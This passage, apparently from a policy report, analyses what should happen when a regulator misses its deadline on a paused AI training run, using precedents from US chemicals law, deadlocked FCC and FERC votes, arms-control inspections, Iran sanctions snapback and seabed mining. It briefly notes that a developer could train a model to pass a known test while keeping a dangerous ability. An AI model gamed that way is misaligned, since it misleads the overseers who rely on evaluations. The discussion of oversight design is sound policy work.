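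Legislators who want to force a decision could penalize the reviewing body instead of the developer. They could require each panel member to publish reasons for failing to decide, or require the agency to refund the developer's fees, as the Mackinac Center proposes for late permits. Members could avoid these penalties by either confirming or lifting the pause, so the pressure would not favor either result.

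## How does the default shift the burden of proof?

A law on AI pauses could require the regulator to prove that a model is dangerous. But if the pause lasts until the panel lifts it, the developer cannot restart without a decision, even if the regulator has proved nothing. When the deadline passes without a decision, the default determines the outcome and the written standard is never applied.

Suppose every member of the panel in the example thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the unfinished model can break into computer systems. They should confirm the pause if the law upholds one whenever a model "may" be dangerous, but lift it if the law requires danger to be more likely than not. If they never vote, the run restarts under a lapse rule and stays paused under the other two rules, whichever standard the law sets.

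American chemicals law provides the best evidence of what happens when legislators reverse a default. In 2016 Congress ended the rule that let a company start making a new chemical if EPA did not act within 90 days, but it kept the deadline.

### Evidence, persuasion and time

A default can move the duty to gather evidence, the duty to persuade, and the cost of waiting. In the day-60 example, they fall as follows:

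| Default | Who must gather evidence | Who must persuade | Who bears the cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse rule | The regulator, though the developer holds most of it | The regulator needs five votes by day 60 | The developer until day 60, then the public |
| Persistence rule | The developer | The developer needs five votes, on any day | The developer, until the panel lifts the pause |
| Escalation rule | The developer | The developer needs five votes by day 60, and after that must win an appeal | The developer, with no review under way after day 60 |

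If the pause lapses when the deadline passes without a decision, the developer gains little by cooperating, so the law needs a separate duty to hand over evidence, enforced by stopping the review clock or imposing a penalty. The developer pays for idle chips during the 60-day pause, but from day 61 other people bear the risk of a model that nobody has finished examining.

A persistence rule reverses this. The regulator needs enough evidence to issue the first order, and after that it can wait. An escalation rule puts the same burden on the developer but adds a deadline. A developer that misses the deadline must persuade an appeal body, which may be reluctant to overturn a halt the law now treats as settled.

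Legislators can split these burdens between the two sides. In a clinical hold on a drug trial, for example, the regulator must first explain the problem, and the company must then resolve it. An AI law could likewise keep a run stopped by default while making the regulator pay for independent tests or justify each further month of delay.

### New chemicals before 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 required companies to notify EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. EPA could restrict the chemical during that time but did not have to reach any conclusion about it. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a risk determination for about 20 percent of submissions and dropped the other 80 percent from review, which let the companies go ahead.

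In *Testimony of Michal Ilana Freedhoff, Ph.D*, Freedhoff (2026) told senators that EPA's silence sometimes meant reviewers had taken a quick look and felt confident that a chemical was safe. In other cases, they did not know enough to be sure, and the 90 days ran out before EPA could act. Freedhoff helped negotiate the 2016 law as a congressional aide and later ran EPA's chemical safety office. She did not estimate how many chemicals fell into each group, so the 80 percent figure does not measure how often a missed deadline released a doubtful chemical.

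The old law gave companies little reason to produce evidence. In *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that companies did not have to test a new chemical before notifying EPA and generally did not do so voluntarily. EPA estimated that only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data, so it mostly predicted toxicity instead.

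GAO's comparison of American, Canadian and European law, also titled *Chemical Regulation*, explains that companies had to hand over any relevant test data they already had. A company that had run no tests had nothing unfavorable to disclose and could still start production on day 91. If a lapse rule for AI required a paused developer to share only its existing results, it could create the same incentive to avoid testing, and the developer might not repeat the day-0 test until the pause had ended.

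### New chemicals since 2016

Since June 2016, EPA has had to make a finding on every new chemical before a company can manufacture it. EPA can extend its 90-day review by up to another 90 days for cause, but the chemical stays off the market even if EPA misses the extended deadline.

EPA now restricts a much larger share of new chemicals, though the size of the increase depends on the counting method. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* gives totals under the old law. Later figures come from EPA and from *Written Testimony of Richard E. Engler, Ph.D* (2026). Engler, a former EPA chemist, testified for an industry coalition.

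| Period | Cases counted | Share with restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 to June 2016 | 40,151 notices | 8 percent |
| Fiscal years 2013 to 2015 | 1,883 notices | 26 percent |
| June 2016 to April 2025, EPA's count | 1,801 decisions | 57 percent |
| June 2016 to February 2026, Engler's count | 1,515 decisions | 85 percent |

The first two rows combine EPA's consent orders, which bind the company that submitted the notice, with its rules on new uses of a chemical, which bind other companies too. These totals are approximate because EPA sometimes issued a rule in a later year than the notice. The 8 percent average also makes the change look too large, since EPA had already become stricter by 2013.

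The two later counts differ mainly because EPA classes a chemical as unrestricted if it found the chemical safe for its expected uses but issued a rule about other uses. Engler appears to count those rules as restrictions, so his figure is more comparable to the earlier rows. Using his figure, the restricted share rose from about a quarter to more than four-fifths.

The 90-day limit did little to speed up decisions. GAO found that, among the reviews EPA completed from 2017 to 2022, it typically finished within 90 days less than 10 percent of the time. For the other chemicals, the default alone determined whether the company could start production on day 91. Most of those companies could have started that day under the old rule but had to wait under the new one.

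According to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), 416 of the 453 new chemicals under EPA review on 28 May 2026 were past the 90-day deadline, and 307 had been waiting for more than a year. The council represents manufacturers, but EPA's figures show a similar queue of 427 notices in April 2025. Nearly a third of those were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) puts the total, including applications for exemptions, at 571 on 1 June 2026, down slightly from 584 in January.

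In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 of the 19 manufacturers interviewed reported delays. Eleven said the review process had harmed relations with customers, ten that it had affected them financially, and six that it gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the industry, and GAO did not check all the claims. Engler described a client that went into liquidation while EPA was still reviewing a chemical the company had submitted several years earlier.

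Favoring existing chemicals creates a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Most chemicals already in use in 1976 never went through a safety review, so keeping a new chemical off the market can prolong the use of a worse one. This argument is weaker for AI, since an older model will usually be less capable than the one in training. It is stronger if the paused model was meant to fix a known flaw in a model the public already uses.

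Every new chemical must wait for EPA's review, so the agency's backlog is a stronger argument for a lapse rule than a backlog of pauses would be.

### What else changed in 2016

Congress did more than reverse the default, so the reversal does not explain all of these results. EPA had previously made determinations on about a fifth of submissions, and now had to make one on every submission. EPA estimated that this increased its workload about fivefold. The agency also received new duties and deadlines for chemicals already on the market, which required time from the same staff.

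The new law also limited EPA's discretion over whether to restrict a new chemical. EPA must now impose a restriction if it finds that the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, including through reasonably foreseeable uses that the company does not intend. It must also issue an order if it has too little information. Under the old law, a chemical that left the reviewers unsure could pass by default, whereas a similar chemical now usually gets restrictions. The default and the stricter standard both contributed to that change, but it is unclear from the totals how much each mattered.

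EPA's policy also affects how often chemicals are restricted. By the agency's own count, the share of decisions that allowed a chemical without restrictions rose from 22 percent in fiscal year 2018 to 77 percent in 2019, then fell to 19 percent in 2023, although Congress did not change the default in those years. Engler's count still shows restrictions on 81 percent of the 2019 decisions, so part of that year's rise probably came from EPA imposing restrictions through separate rules instead of orders.

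The causes of the delays are also in dispute. Borst (2025), in *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, reported that EPA had blamed a lack of staff and money, while GAO had sided with manufacturers and blamed the lack of a standardized process. Freedhoff told senators that the program still had only about half the resources it needed. Engler replied that money was not the problem, since the number of decisions had not changed substantially after a budget increase in fiscal year 2023. His own table gives some reason to doubt this, because decisions rose from 101 in 2023 to 144 in 2024, then fell to 89 in 2025, when many experienced staff left EPA.

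Companies now submit far fewer new chemicals. EPA received 589 of the main type of notice in fiscal year 2015 and, according to Engler, 156 in 2025. He blames unpredictable reviews and customers' reluctance to buy restricted chemicals. But the steepest fall, from 371 notices to 178, came in fiscal year 2019, more than two years after the default changed. Delays may have taken that long to discourage companies, but the gap could also point to other causes.

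### Proposals to change the law again

Republicans in both houses of Congress circulated drafts in early 2026 that would lower the burden on manufacturers. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion draft of legislation to modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would add a "more likely than not" test to EPA's findings on new chemicals. The Senate draft contains a similar change. The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (2026) describes other wording changes that would reduce what companies must show.

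These changes would move the duty to persuade without necessarily changing the default. EPA would find it harder to justify a restriction, but a company would still have to wait for a finding. Freedhoff pointed out that the new test is circular, because EPA might have to show that a chemical was probably harmful before it could demand the data needed to find out. An AI law would have the same problem if a regulator had to prove that a model was probably dangerous before it could order the developer to test it.

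The Senate draft might also restore the old default. Freedhoff warned that it did not make clear whether a chemical could enter the market if the review period expired before EPA finished. If the time limit ended the review automatically, she argued, the law would return to the less protective system that existed before 2016. The draft would also stop EPA from seeking an extension because of its own delays, even those caused by staff losses outside its control.

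In August, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken TSCA, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026). Congress had a reason to act in 2026 because EPA's authority to collect fees from companies was about to expire. The authority was due to end on 30 September, and the fees pay for about a quarter of the program, as Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate EPW Committee Examines Draft TSCA Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act* (2026) explains.

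### Can a developer prove that a model is safe?

A law that places the burden on developers can set a standard short of certainty, which would address the common objection that a cautious panel could always ask for another test. For example, the law could require outside testers to spend two weeks trying to make the model break into a set of practice systems, and treat the burden as met if the testers fail. The developer would then have a task it could finish. The regulator would have to decide in advance how much risk it could accept, but it has to answer that question under any default.

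EPA's record shows that companies can meet this kind of burden. By the agency's count, between June 2016 and April 2025 it allowed 777 new chemicals or new uses without restrictions and another 1,001 with restrictions. It kept only 23 off the market, either permanently or until it had more data. When evidence was incomplete, EPA therefore usually granted limited permission rather than imposing a ban. An AI panel could similarly let training resume with restricted access to the model and repeated tests.

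But tests are of little use if passing them doesn't change the outcome. Engler told senators that companies have "no way to test out of a restriction" unless the results show low hazard to both health and the environment. One client had developed a biodegradable laundry ingredient, and EPA worried that it might harm aquatic life. Using EPA's worst-case models, the company calculated that exceeding the agency's threshold at one site would take seven times the ingredient's annual production. EPA restricted it anyway, reasoning that somebody could exceed the threshold in the future.

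Engler argues that many companies now skip expensive tests because the results neither shorten the review nor prevent a restriction. He represents companies that want looser rules, so his examples may not be typical. If he is right, the 2016 law moved the burden to companies without giving them much reason to produce evidence. A paused AI developer would likewise lose its incentive to investigate its own model if the panel could reject any result on the grounds that a different test might have gone badly.

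Fixed tests also have weaknesses. A developer could train its model to pass a known test without removing the dangerous ability, and a test for hacking would miss a model that could help design a weapon. The regulator therefore needs some freedom to look further. A reasonable compromise is for a pass to shift the burden of proof back to the regulator. The run would restart after a short period unless the regulator identified a specific danger that the test had missed, rather than just the possibility of one.

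A developer could also meet its burden by showing that it has contained the danger. Engler describes a chemical used to make semiconductors, which catches fire on contact with air. The manufacturer therefore had to keep it in a sealed system, which also protected workers from exposure. A model that can hack might likewise be safe to train further in a secure, isolated environment.

Freedhoff's criticism of the Senate draft shows the limit of this argument. Freedhoff objected that one provision might require EPA to assume that if one company controls exposure well, every company always will. Isolation during training is likewise weak evidence that a model will be safe after release, when other people will run it. Evidence of containment could justify restarting a training run, but the developer should need further evidence before releasing the model.

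### Making the agency justify its delay

Sant'Ambrogio, in *Agency Delays* (2011), proposed a way to shift the burden of proof during lawsuits over agency delays, in which a judge must decide whether a delay is reasonable. This burden concerns the delay and is separate from the burden of proving that a chemical or an AI model is dangerous.

While an agency is still choosing which problems to work on, a person suing over a delay would have to show that its harms are significant and clearly outweigh its likely benefits. Judges know less than the agency about its other work, so they should usually respect its priorities. Once the agency has begun substantive work on a problem, it would have to justify further delay. By then it has acknowledged that the matter is important, and its claim to be too busy is less convincing. An industry or politicians are also more likely by this stage to try to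 derail a decision they can see coming.

For regulations, Sant'Ambrogio would have courts presume that a delay is unreasonable after two years. The agency could rebut this by explaining how more time would improve the decision enough to justify the delay. He illustrates the comparison with a workplace safety rule that should prevent 100 injuries a year. A rushed rule would prevent 95, while a rule issued a year later would prevent 98. Waiting would allow 95 injuries in the first year that the rushed rule would have prevented. The later rule would prevent three more injuries than the rushed rule in each following year, so it would take more than 30 years to make up the difference.

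He accepts that the risk of serious damage from a hasty decision can justify taking longer. The calculation assumes that the agency knows roughly what the extra year will achieve. An AI panel may not know whether two more weeks of testing will settle the question or only add another ambiguous result.

On this reasoning, the agency should have to justify delay from the first day of an AI pause. It already treated the case as urgent when it stopped the run, so it cannot claim to be still deciding whether the case deserves attention. Day 60 could replace the two-year mark. After that, the panel would have to explain what work remained, how long it would take and how the result might affect the decision. It could justify waiting until day 75 for outside testers to finish repeating the day-0 test, but not waiting indefinitely because one member was unsure.

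Requiring the panel to justify its delay would fit well with a persistence rule, which keeps the pause in force after the deadline passes. The remedy for an unjustified delay is a court-ordered timetable, backed by the threat of contempt, and the run would stay paused in the meantime. The developer would no longer have to prove that the delay was unreasonable, but it would still have to persuade the panel to lift the pause.

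Sant'Ambrogio recognizes that agencies might delay substantive work to keep the more lenient treatment. A law on AI pauses could prevent this by shifting the burden when the regulator issues its order, since the order's date is easy to establish. Critics could also call any fixed period arbitrary, but he answers that the agency can rebut the presumption in a difficult case.

The proposal would need another change to protect AI developers. Sant'Ambrogio measures the harm from delay against the goals of the statute, and he mostly has in mind people waiting for protection or benefits. If an AI law's only stated goal were to prevent catastrophes, a court might give little weight to a developer's idle chips or lost lead over rivals. The law should therefore state that these losses count as harm from delay.

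A court could do little about a panel that was late because it lacked staff. Sant'Ambrogio concedes that judges cannot provide the money for more staff, though ruling the delay unreasonable might help persuade Congress to provide it.

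## What happens when the reviewers are deadlocked?

In a voting body, the side that opposes the default outcome needs a majority to avoid it. If the panel in the example splits four to four with one abstention, the run restarts under a lapse rule but not under the other two rules. Members who know the default can therefore get that outcome by preventing a decision.

Tied votes at two American agencies have had large effects by triggering the default outcome. The default matters even more when countries vote, because treaties often require a large majority or give some governments a veto.

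### How many members can block a decision?

If a body has *n* members and needs *m* votes to act, any *n* − *m* + 1 members can block action by voting no, abstaining or staying away. The panel needs five votes out of nine, so blocking takes five members. If all nine members vote for one of two sides, one side gets at least five votes and the default never applies. It applied in the example only because one member abstained.

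A higher threshold changes this:

| Votes needed to confirm or lift | Members who can block | Splits that trigger the default even if everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | None |
| 6 | 4 | 5–4, either way |
| 7 | 3 | 5–4 or 6–3, either way |
| 9 | 1 | Every split except 9–0 |

A legislature might require seven of nine votes to confirm a halt, so that the halt has broad support. Whether this threshold helps or hurts the developer depends on the default. Under a lapse rule, three members could restart a run that the other six considered dangerous. Under a persistence rule, if lifting the pause also took seven votes, three members could keep a run stopped that the other six considered safe.

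Empty seats also make deadlock more likely. One vacancy leaves a nine-member panel with eight members, who can split four to four without any abstentions. If the law sets a quorum (a minimum attendance for a valid vote), a minority can prevent a decision by staying away.

### The tie that deregulated Verizon

In March 2006, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had four members instead of its usual five. Verizon had asked it to stop applying several rules to broadband services the company sold to businesses. By law, such a petition counts as granted if the FCC does not deny it in time. According to Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, the petition covered all the duties Verizon owed its business customers as a common carrier, a company that must serve everyone on fair terms.

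The commissioners split two to two on a draft order that would have granted part of Verizon's petition and denied the rest. They adopted nothing before the deadline, so Verizon received everything it had asked for.

Suppose four members of an AI review panel support a draft that would let the training run resume under close monitoring, and four oppose it, some because they want a full halt. Under a lapse rule, the run would restart on day 61 with no monitoring, so the members who held out for a halt would get the least restrictive outcome. The panel could reduce this risk by voting on several options in turn and counting votes for a halt as votes for monitoring if the halt fails.

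Verizon's competitors argued in court that a tied vote normally leaves things as they are, so the tie had denied the petition. In *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007), the D.C. Circuit accepted the general rule but held that it did not help the competitors. Only a majority can act for the FCC, so the tie neither granted nor denied the petition. Congress had specified what would happen if the FCC did not deny a petition, and in the court's view Congress had granted this one.

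The competitors also argued that the grant was arbitrary, but the court replied that there was no agency action to review. Judges normally examine an agency's reasons, and a deadlocked agency has none. The two supporters of the draft had published a joint statement, but they were not speaking for the FCC and had not argued for a full grant.

The court conceded that this could put the hardest cases beyond review, since they are the most likely to divide the commissioners. Two senior House Democrats, John Dingell and Ed Markey, called for written opinions and an end to grants by inaction, according to the Benton Institute's *U.S. court lets stand Verizon deregulation*.

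The decision relied on an earlier case that is closer to a lapse rule. Congress had imposed safeguards on certain long-distance telephone services that would end after three years unless the FCC extended the safeguards. When they expired, AT&T sued, arguing that the FCC had to explain why it had let them expire. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in 2004 because Congress, not the FCC, had ended the safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day order has much the same structure, so if it lapsed, a court would probably find that nobody had made a decision the public could challenge.

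### A power-market rule and a right to appeal

Congress has fixed the problem of deadlocked votes for one agency, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which checks whether wholesale electricity prices are just and reasonable. A utility can propose a change on 60 days' notice, and the change takes effect if FERC does not act. FERC has five seats and a quorum of three, so it can vote with four members, who can split evenly.

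In 2016 the D.C. Circuit held that it could not review a change that had taken effect after such a tie. It said any unfairness came from the statute and was for Congress to fix. Congress amended the law in 2018. If FERC misses the deadline because its members are split two to two, or because it lacks a quorum, the law now treats the failure as an order accepting the change. Each commissioner must also explain their views in writing on the record. An opponent first asks FERC to reconsider, and can go to court if the deadlock continues for another 30 days.

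The first court to use this power did so in a dispute over PJM Interconnection, which manages the grid for about 50 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM runs auctions in which it pays power plants to commit to supplying electricity three years later. In 2019 FERC voted two to one to make PJM raise the bids of plants that received state subsidies, because their low bids could push down the price for everyone. PJM proposed a much narrower rule on 30 July 2021. The four commissioners then in office split two to two, so the new rule took effect in September and replaced the one the majority had ordered in 2019.

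Associations of power producers challenged the result, arguing that a deadlocked commission has no reasons of its own, so a court must always find its action arbitrary. The Third Circuit rejected this argument in *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), because it would have let any opponent cancel a rule made by default simply by suing. State regulators from Pennsylvania and Ohio wanted the judges to decide for themselves whether the new rule was just and reasonable, but the court rejected that too. It reviewed the rule as it would one that a majority had adopted, and treated the commissioners' statements as part of the record.

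The two commissioners who supported the new rule argued in an 86-page statement that the 2019 rule ignored power plants that states were paying for anyway, which could cost consumers $3.4 billion by 2030. The two opponents considered the new rule anti-competitive. The court found the supporters' reasons adequate and upheld the new rule.

The 2018 law gives the losing side written reasons and a hearing, but the default outcome still has a large advantage. The court gave two commissioners who could not persuade a third the same deference that courts give to a majority. It saw no serious problem with this, because two votes would have been a majority if only three commissioners had been present.

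A law on AI pauses could copy the duty to publish reasons and the right to appeal, but it would need to specify who can appeal. The developer would do so under a persistence rule. Under a lapse rule, the people who lose are members of the public who may not know the run exists, so the law should let the regulator appeal for them and let the court keep the pause in force during the appeal. A deferential court would still uphold most defaults. An appeal body that examined the evidence afresh, like the planning court in New South Wales, would do more to correct outcomes that arose only because the vote was deadlocked.

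### Two rules for inspections

Arms-control treaties have to specify whether supporters or opponents of an inspection must win the vote when one state suspects another of cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have opposite defaults.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state. *Article IX* of the Convention lets the Executive Council stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. They must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the Convention's scope. Preparations continue while the Council deliberates. The threshold is unusually high even for this body, which generally needs two thirds to decide matters of substance, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*. (The OPCW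 is the organization that enforces the Convention.)

Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection would need the approval of at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members (CTBTO, 2023). The Council would have 96 hours to decide, and if it did not approve the request, preparations would stop.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Votes that decide the matter | 31 to stop the inspection | 30 to allow it |
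| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Default | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Members who can secure the default | 11 | 22 |

Suppose a third of each council supports an inspection, a third opposes it and the rest are undecided. The chemical weapons inspection would go ahead, but the nuclear inspection would not. A state with many allies would have a fair chance of blocking a nuclear inspection, but it would need a near-consensus to block a chemical weapons inspection.

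The Convention also bars the requesting state and the inspected state from taking part in the decision. Because the threshold counts all members, excluding a member makes the inspection harder to block. If both states sit on the Council, 39 members can vote and 31 must still oppose the inspection to stop it, so it goes ahead if at least nine of the 39 don't vote against it.

This default means a state could harass a rival by demanding access to its factory. The Convention deals with such abuse mainly after the inspection, when the Council reviews the inspectors' final report and considers whether the requesting state abused its right. If it did, the Council examines whether that state should pay some of the cost. During the inspection, the inspected state can protect sensitive equipment and confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons.

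Under the test-ban treaty, the default changes partway through an inspection. Inspections are hard to start, but once inspectors have sent the Council a progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to end it. An AI treaty could likewise require strong support among members both to impose a pause and to lift it.

Neither rule has been tested much. No state appears to have requested a challenge inspection, and the test-ban treaty has not entered into force. An inspection is also less burdensome than a pause, because it ends after days or weeks and produces evidence, while a paused training run may produce none. The Convention's default is therefore a better model for giving inspectors access to a paused run than for deciding how long the pause should last.

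### The return of sanctions on Iran

One state can block a decision in the UN Security Council. A substantive decision needs votes from nine of the 15 members and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, so Russia or China could have vetoed any new sanctions on Iran in 2025.

The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran planned for deadlock. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions, and Security Council Resolution 2231 endorsed the deal. Under paragraph 11 of the resolution, a participant could notify the Council of a significant breach (UN News, 2025). If the Council did not adopt a resolution to continue the relief within 30 days, the old sanctions returned automatically.

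Under the snapback procedure, UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. Russia and China therefore could not veto the return of sanctions, while France, the United Kingdom or the United States could each veto continued relief. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* describes the procedure as designed to prevent a veto.

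France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. Two resolutions then failed by the same margin, and a year later a third failed because of a veto:

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Effect of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue the relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Sanctions due to return on 27 September |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Sanctions returned the next day |
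| 17 September 2026 | Extend the mandate for expert monitoring | 11 | 2 | 2 | The mandate ended |

The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the relief. That was five votes short, so the resolution would have failed even without a veto. The nine votes against it would have been enough to impose sanctions under the ordinary rule if no permanent member had objected. Snapback therefore let the majority prevail over two permanent members that could have vetoed new sanctions. It would also have let a single permanent member bring the sanctions back against the wishes of the other 14 members.

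Russia and China proposed the six-month extension to allow more time for talks. Some opponents said they might have accepted more time if Iran had met specific conditions. Slovenia, for example, wanted any extension to come with precisely defined conditions. The states that preferred sanctions had no need to compromise, because the sanctions would take effect the next day anyway.

### A default that some states reject

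The vote did not settle whether the sanctions were valid. Russia had argued beforehand that there were no legal grounds for snapback, and called the three European governments "chronic violators" of the deal. The British representative replied that the resolution required only a notification. After the second vote, Russia's representative said "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Iran's foreign minister called any attempt to revive the sanctions "null and void" and said the nuclear restrictions would expire on 18 October.

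The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as having been in force since 27 September 2025. The permanent members were still divided in June 2026, when Russia demanded a vote on whether the Council should meet to discuss the sanctions committee. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that 11 members voted to hold the meeting and that Russia and China voted against it.

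Snapback also revived the committee that oversees the sanctions and a panel of experts to report on violations, but both needed further decisions before they could work. Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, reported in September that the committee still had no chair and was largely paralyzed. Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, explains that the Secretary-General proposed experts for the panel, but the Council never approved them by consensus, as required. Russia and China then vetoed the extension of the panel's mandate.

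The sanctions and their monitoring thus had opposite defaults. The sanctions stay in force until the Council votes to lift them, and any of the three Western permanent members can block that. The monitoring would end unless the Council voted to extend it, which Russia or China could block. Russia and China blocked the extension, which left the sanctions in place with no independent experts to report on violations.

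Other states can partly fill such a gap. After Russia's veto ended UN monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024, a group of governments set up their own team. France is considering ways to enforce the Iran sanctions, and a similar team is one possibility, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). But Russia and China have no reason to accept findings from a team their rivals run.

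An AI treaty could have the same flaw if a pause continued by default but the inspectors' mandate needed a vote to renew. A deadlock would then leave the training run officially paused, with no independent inspectors to check the chips. The treaty should keep the inspectors' mandate and budget in force for as long as the pause lasts, without another vote.

### The seabed two-year rule

The effect of a missed deadline can also be unclear because the rule is badly drafted. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters. A 1994 agreement lets a member state ask the Authority's Council to finish its mining regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and somebody has applied to mine, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application under the general principles of the law of the sea.

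Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsored a mining company, invoked the rule in June 2021. The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without regulations. States disagreed about whether the Council then had to approve an application, at least provisionally, or whether its duty to consider an application included the power to reject it. Later that month the Council declared that commercial mining should not take place without regulations, but it did not resolve what it would do with an application.

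No application was pending, so the dispute had no immediate effect. The Council aimed to adopt the regulations in 2025 but ended its July session that year without doing so. In April, Nauru's partner, The Metals Company, had applied for permission under the law of the United States, which is not a member of the Authority. Missing the deadline had led to neither regulations nor a clear legal route to mining.

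The Council's voting rules would have made the dispute more serious if the company had applied to the Authority. If an expert commission recommends approving a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that also includes a majority in each of four groups of members. Three of those groups have only four members each, so two states in one group could block a rejection. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the law treats the plan as approved.

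Drafters of an AI treaty can avoid Nauru's problem by stating whether training may resume if the deadline passes without a decision. A duty to "consider" restarting the run would leave members arguing over what they owed the developer after the deadline. The Metals Company's move also shows that a developer facing a deadlocked council may seek approval from a government outside the treaty.

### When the host state has a vote

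Suppose an AI treaty has a 15-member council that needs ten votes to confirm or lift a pause. The council's inspectors have stopped a training run in one member state, the host, which wants the run to restart because the developer is a leading national company. The number of allies it needs depends on the default and on whether it can vote:

| Default | Host's role | Other states that can block a decision | Result of blocking |
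|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse rule | Votes | 5 | The run restarts |
| Lapse rule | Excluded | 5 | The run restarts |
| Persistence rule | Votes | 6 | The run stays off |
| Persistence rule | Excluded | 5 | The run stays off |

Excluding the host from the vote makes no difference under the lapse rule. The other 14 states still need ten votes to confirm the pause, so the host's absence has the same effect as a vote against. If the treaty lowered the threshold to nine whenever it excluded a host, the host would need six allies instead of five to block confirmation. Under a persistence rule, exclusion works without a change to the threshold, because the host can no longer supply one of the ten votes needed to restart the run.

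The treaty should also exclude from the vote the state whose complaint led to the pause, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. That state may be the host's main competitor in AI and would then have reasons unrelated to safety to keep the run paused. Allies of both states would still vote, so this rule would reduce conflicts of interest but not eliminate them.

A veto would make these numbers irrelevant. The countries most likely to host the largest training runs are also the most likely to demand a veto as a condition of joining. Under a lapse rule, such a country could let any training run on its own territory resume by refusing to confirm the pause. Under a persistence rule, its rival could keep the run stopped indefinitely. The first council in the 2025 draft AI treaty would have only two members. If both had to agree, the default would settle every dispute between them.

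As in the Iran procedure, the default could be set so that the host's veto cannot release the run. Governments would probably accept this only if they trusted whoever could start the procedure. Under Resolution 2231, one participant's complaint was enough to start it, and nobody had to confirm that the complaint was well founded. A similar rule for AI would let a state halt its rival's most advanced run with an accusation and then veto the run's release.

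The seabed rules are a better starting point because the experts' advice takes effect by default. For example, the treaty's technical staff could publish a recommendation by day 50 to lift the pause, keep it or let training resume under conditions. The recommendation would take effect on day 60 unless two thirds of the council, excluding the host and the complaining state, voted to reject it. If governments deadlocked, the recommendation would stand, and neither the host nor the complaining state could block it alone.

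States would still fight over who appointed the experts. The Council's failure to approve a panel for Iran shows how easily one or two governments can disable a body by refusing to staff it. The treaty could reduce this risk by requiring states to appoint experts for fixed terms before any dispute arose and keeping those experts in office until their successors took over.

The host government must also be willing to obey the default. Iran and its supporters rejected a default that most of the Council accepted, and a government that controls the data center could likewise declare a pause invalid and switch the chips back on. The treaty could name a tribunal to decide whether a pause was valid and require the run to stay off until it ruled. A determined government could still refuse to comply, but other members would have an agreed basis for responding, for example by cutting off its supply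 of new chips.

The experts might also be divided, or find the evidence too weak to recommend anything. In either case, the treaty would still need a fixed default.

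## Who gains from stalling, and how does the clock change decisions?

Panel members can block a decision by tying the vote. People without a vote can block one by using up the panel's time, which benefits them when they prefer the default to the decision they expect. Under a lapse rule, it is mainly developers who have a reason to stall, while under the other two rules it is their rivals. In disputes over dams, pipelines and casinos, reviewers have also evaded deadlines, sometimes with the applicant's help.

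### What stalling is worth

Suppose the panel in the example has a 20 percent chance, *a*, of reaching day 60 without a decision when everyone cooperates. The developer could raise this chance to 50 percent, *b*, by handing over its logs late, arguing about confidentiality and sending far more documents than anyone can read. Let *r* be the chance that a completed review would confirm the pause, and *V* the value to the developer of resuming the run.

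Under a lapse rule, the chance that the run resumes is:

- *a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) if the developer cooperates
- *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*) if the developer stalls

The second probability is higher by (*b* − *a*) × *r*, so stalling is worth about (*b* − *a*) × *r* × *V* to the developer. The formula includes *r* because stalling helps only in cases the developer would otherwise have lost.

Under a persistence rule, a rival company may want the panel to miss its deadline. The rival gains only if the panel would otherwise have lifted the pause. If *W* is the value to the rival of the pause continuing, then by the same steps, stalling is worth about (*b* − *a*) × (1 − *r*) × *W* to the rival.

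*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports a suspension in June 2026. In that case, *V* would have included Anthropic's lost sales, and *W* would have included any customers who moved to a competitor.

The table uses invented values. *V* is $200 million. *W* is $100 million under a persistence rule. It rises to $300 million under an escalation rule because a confirmed halt would keep the developer out of the market for longer.

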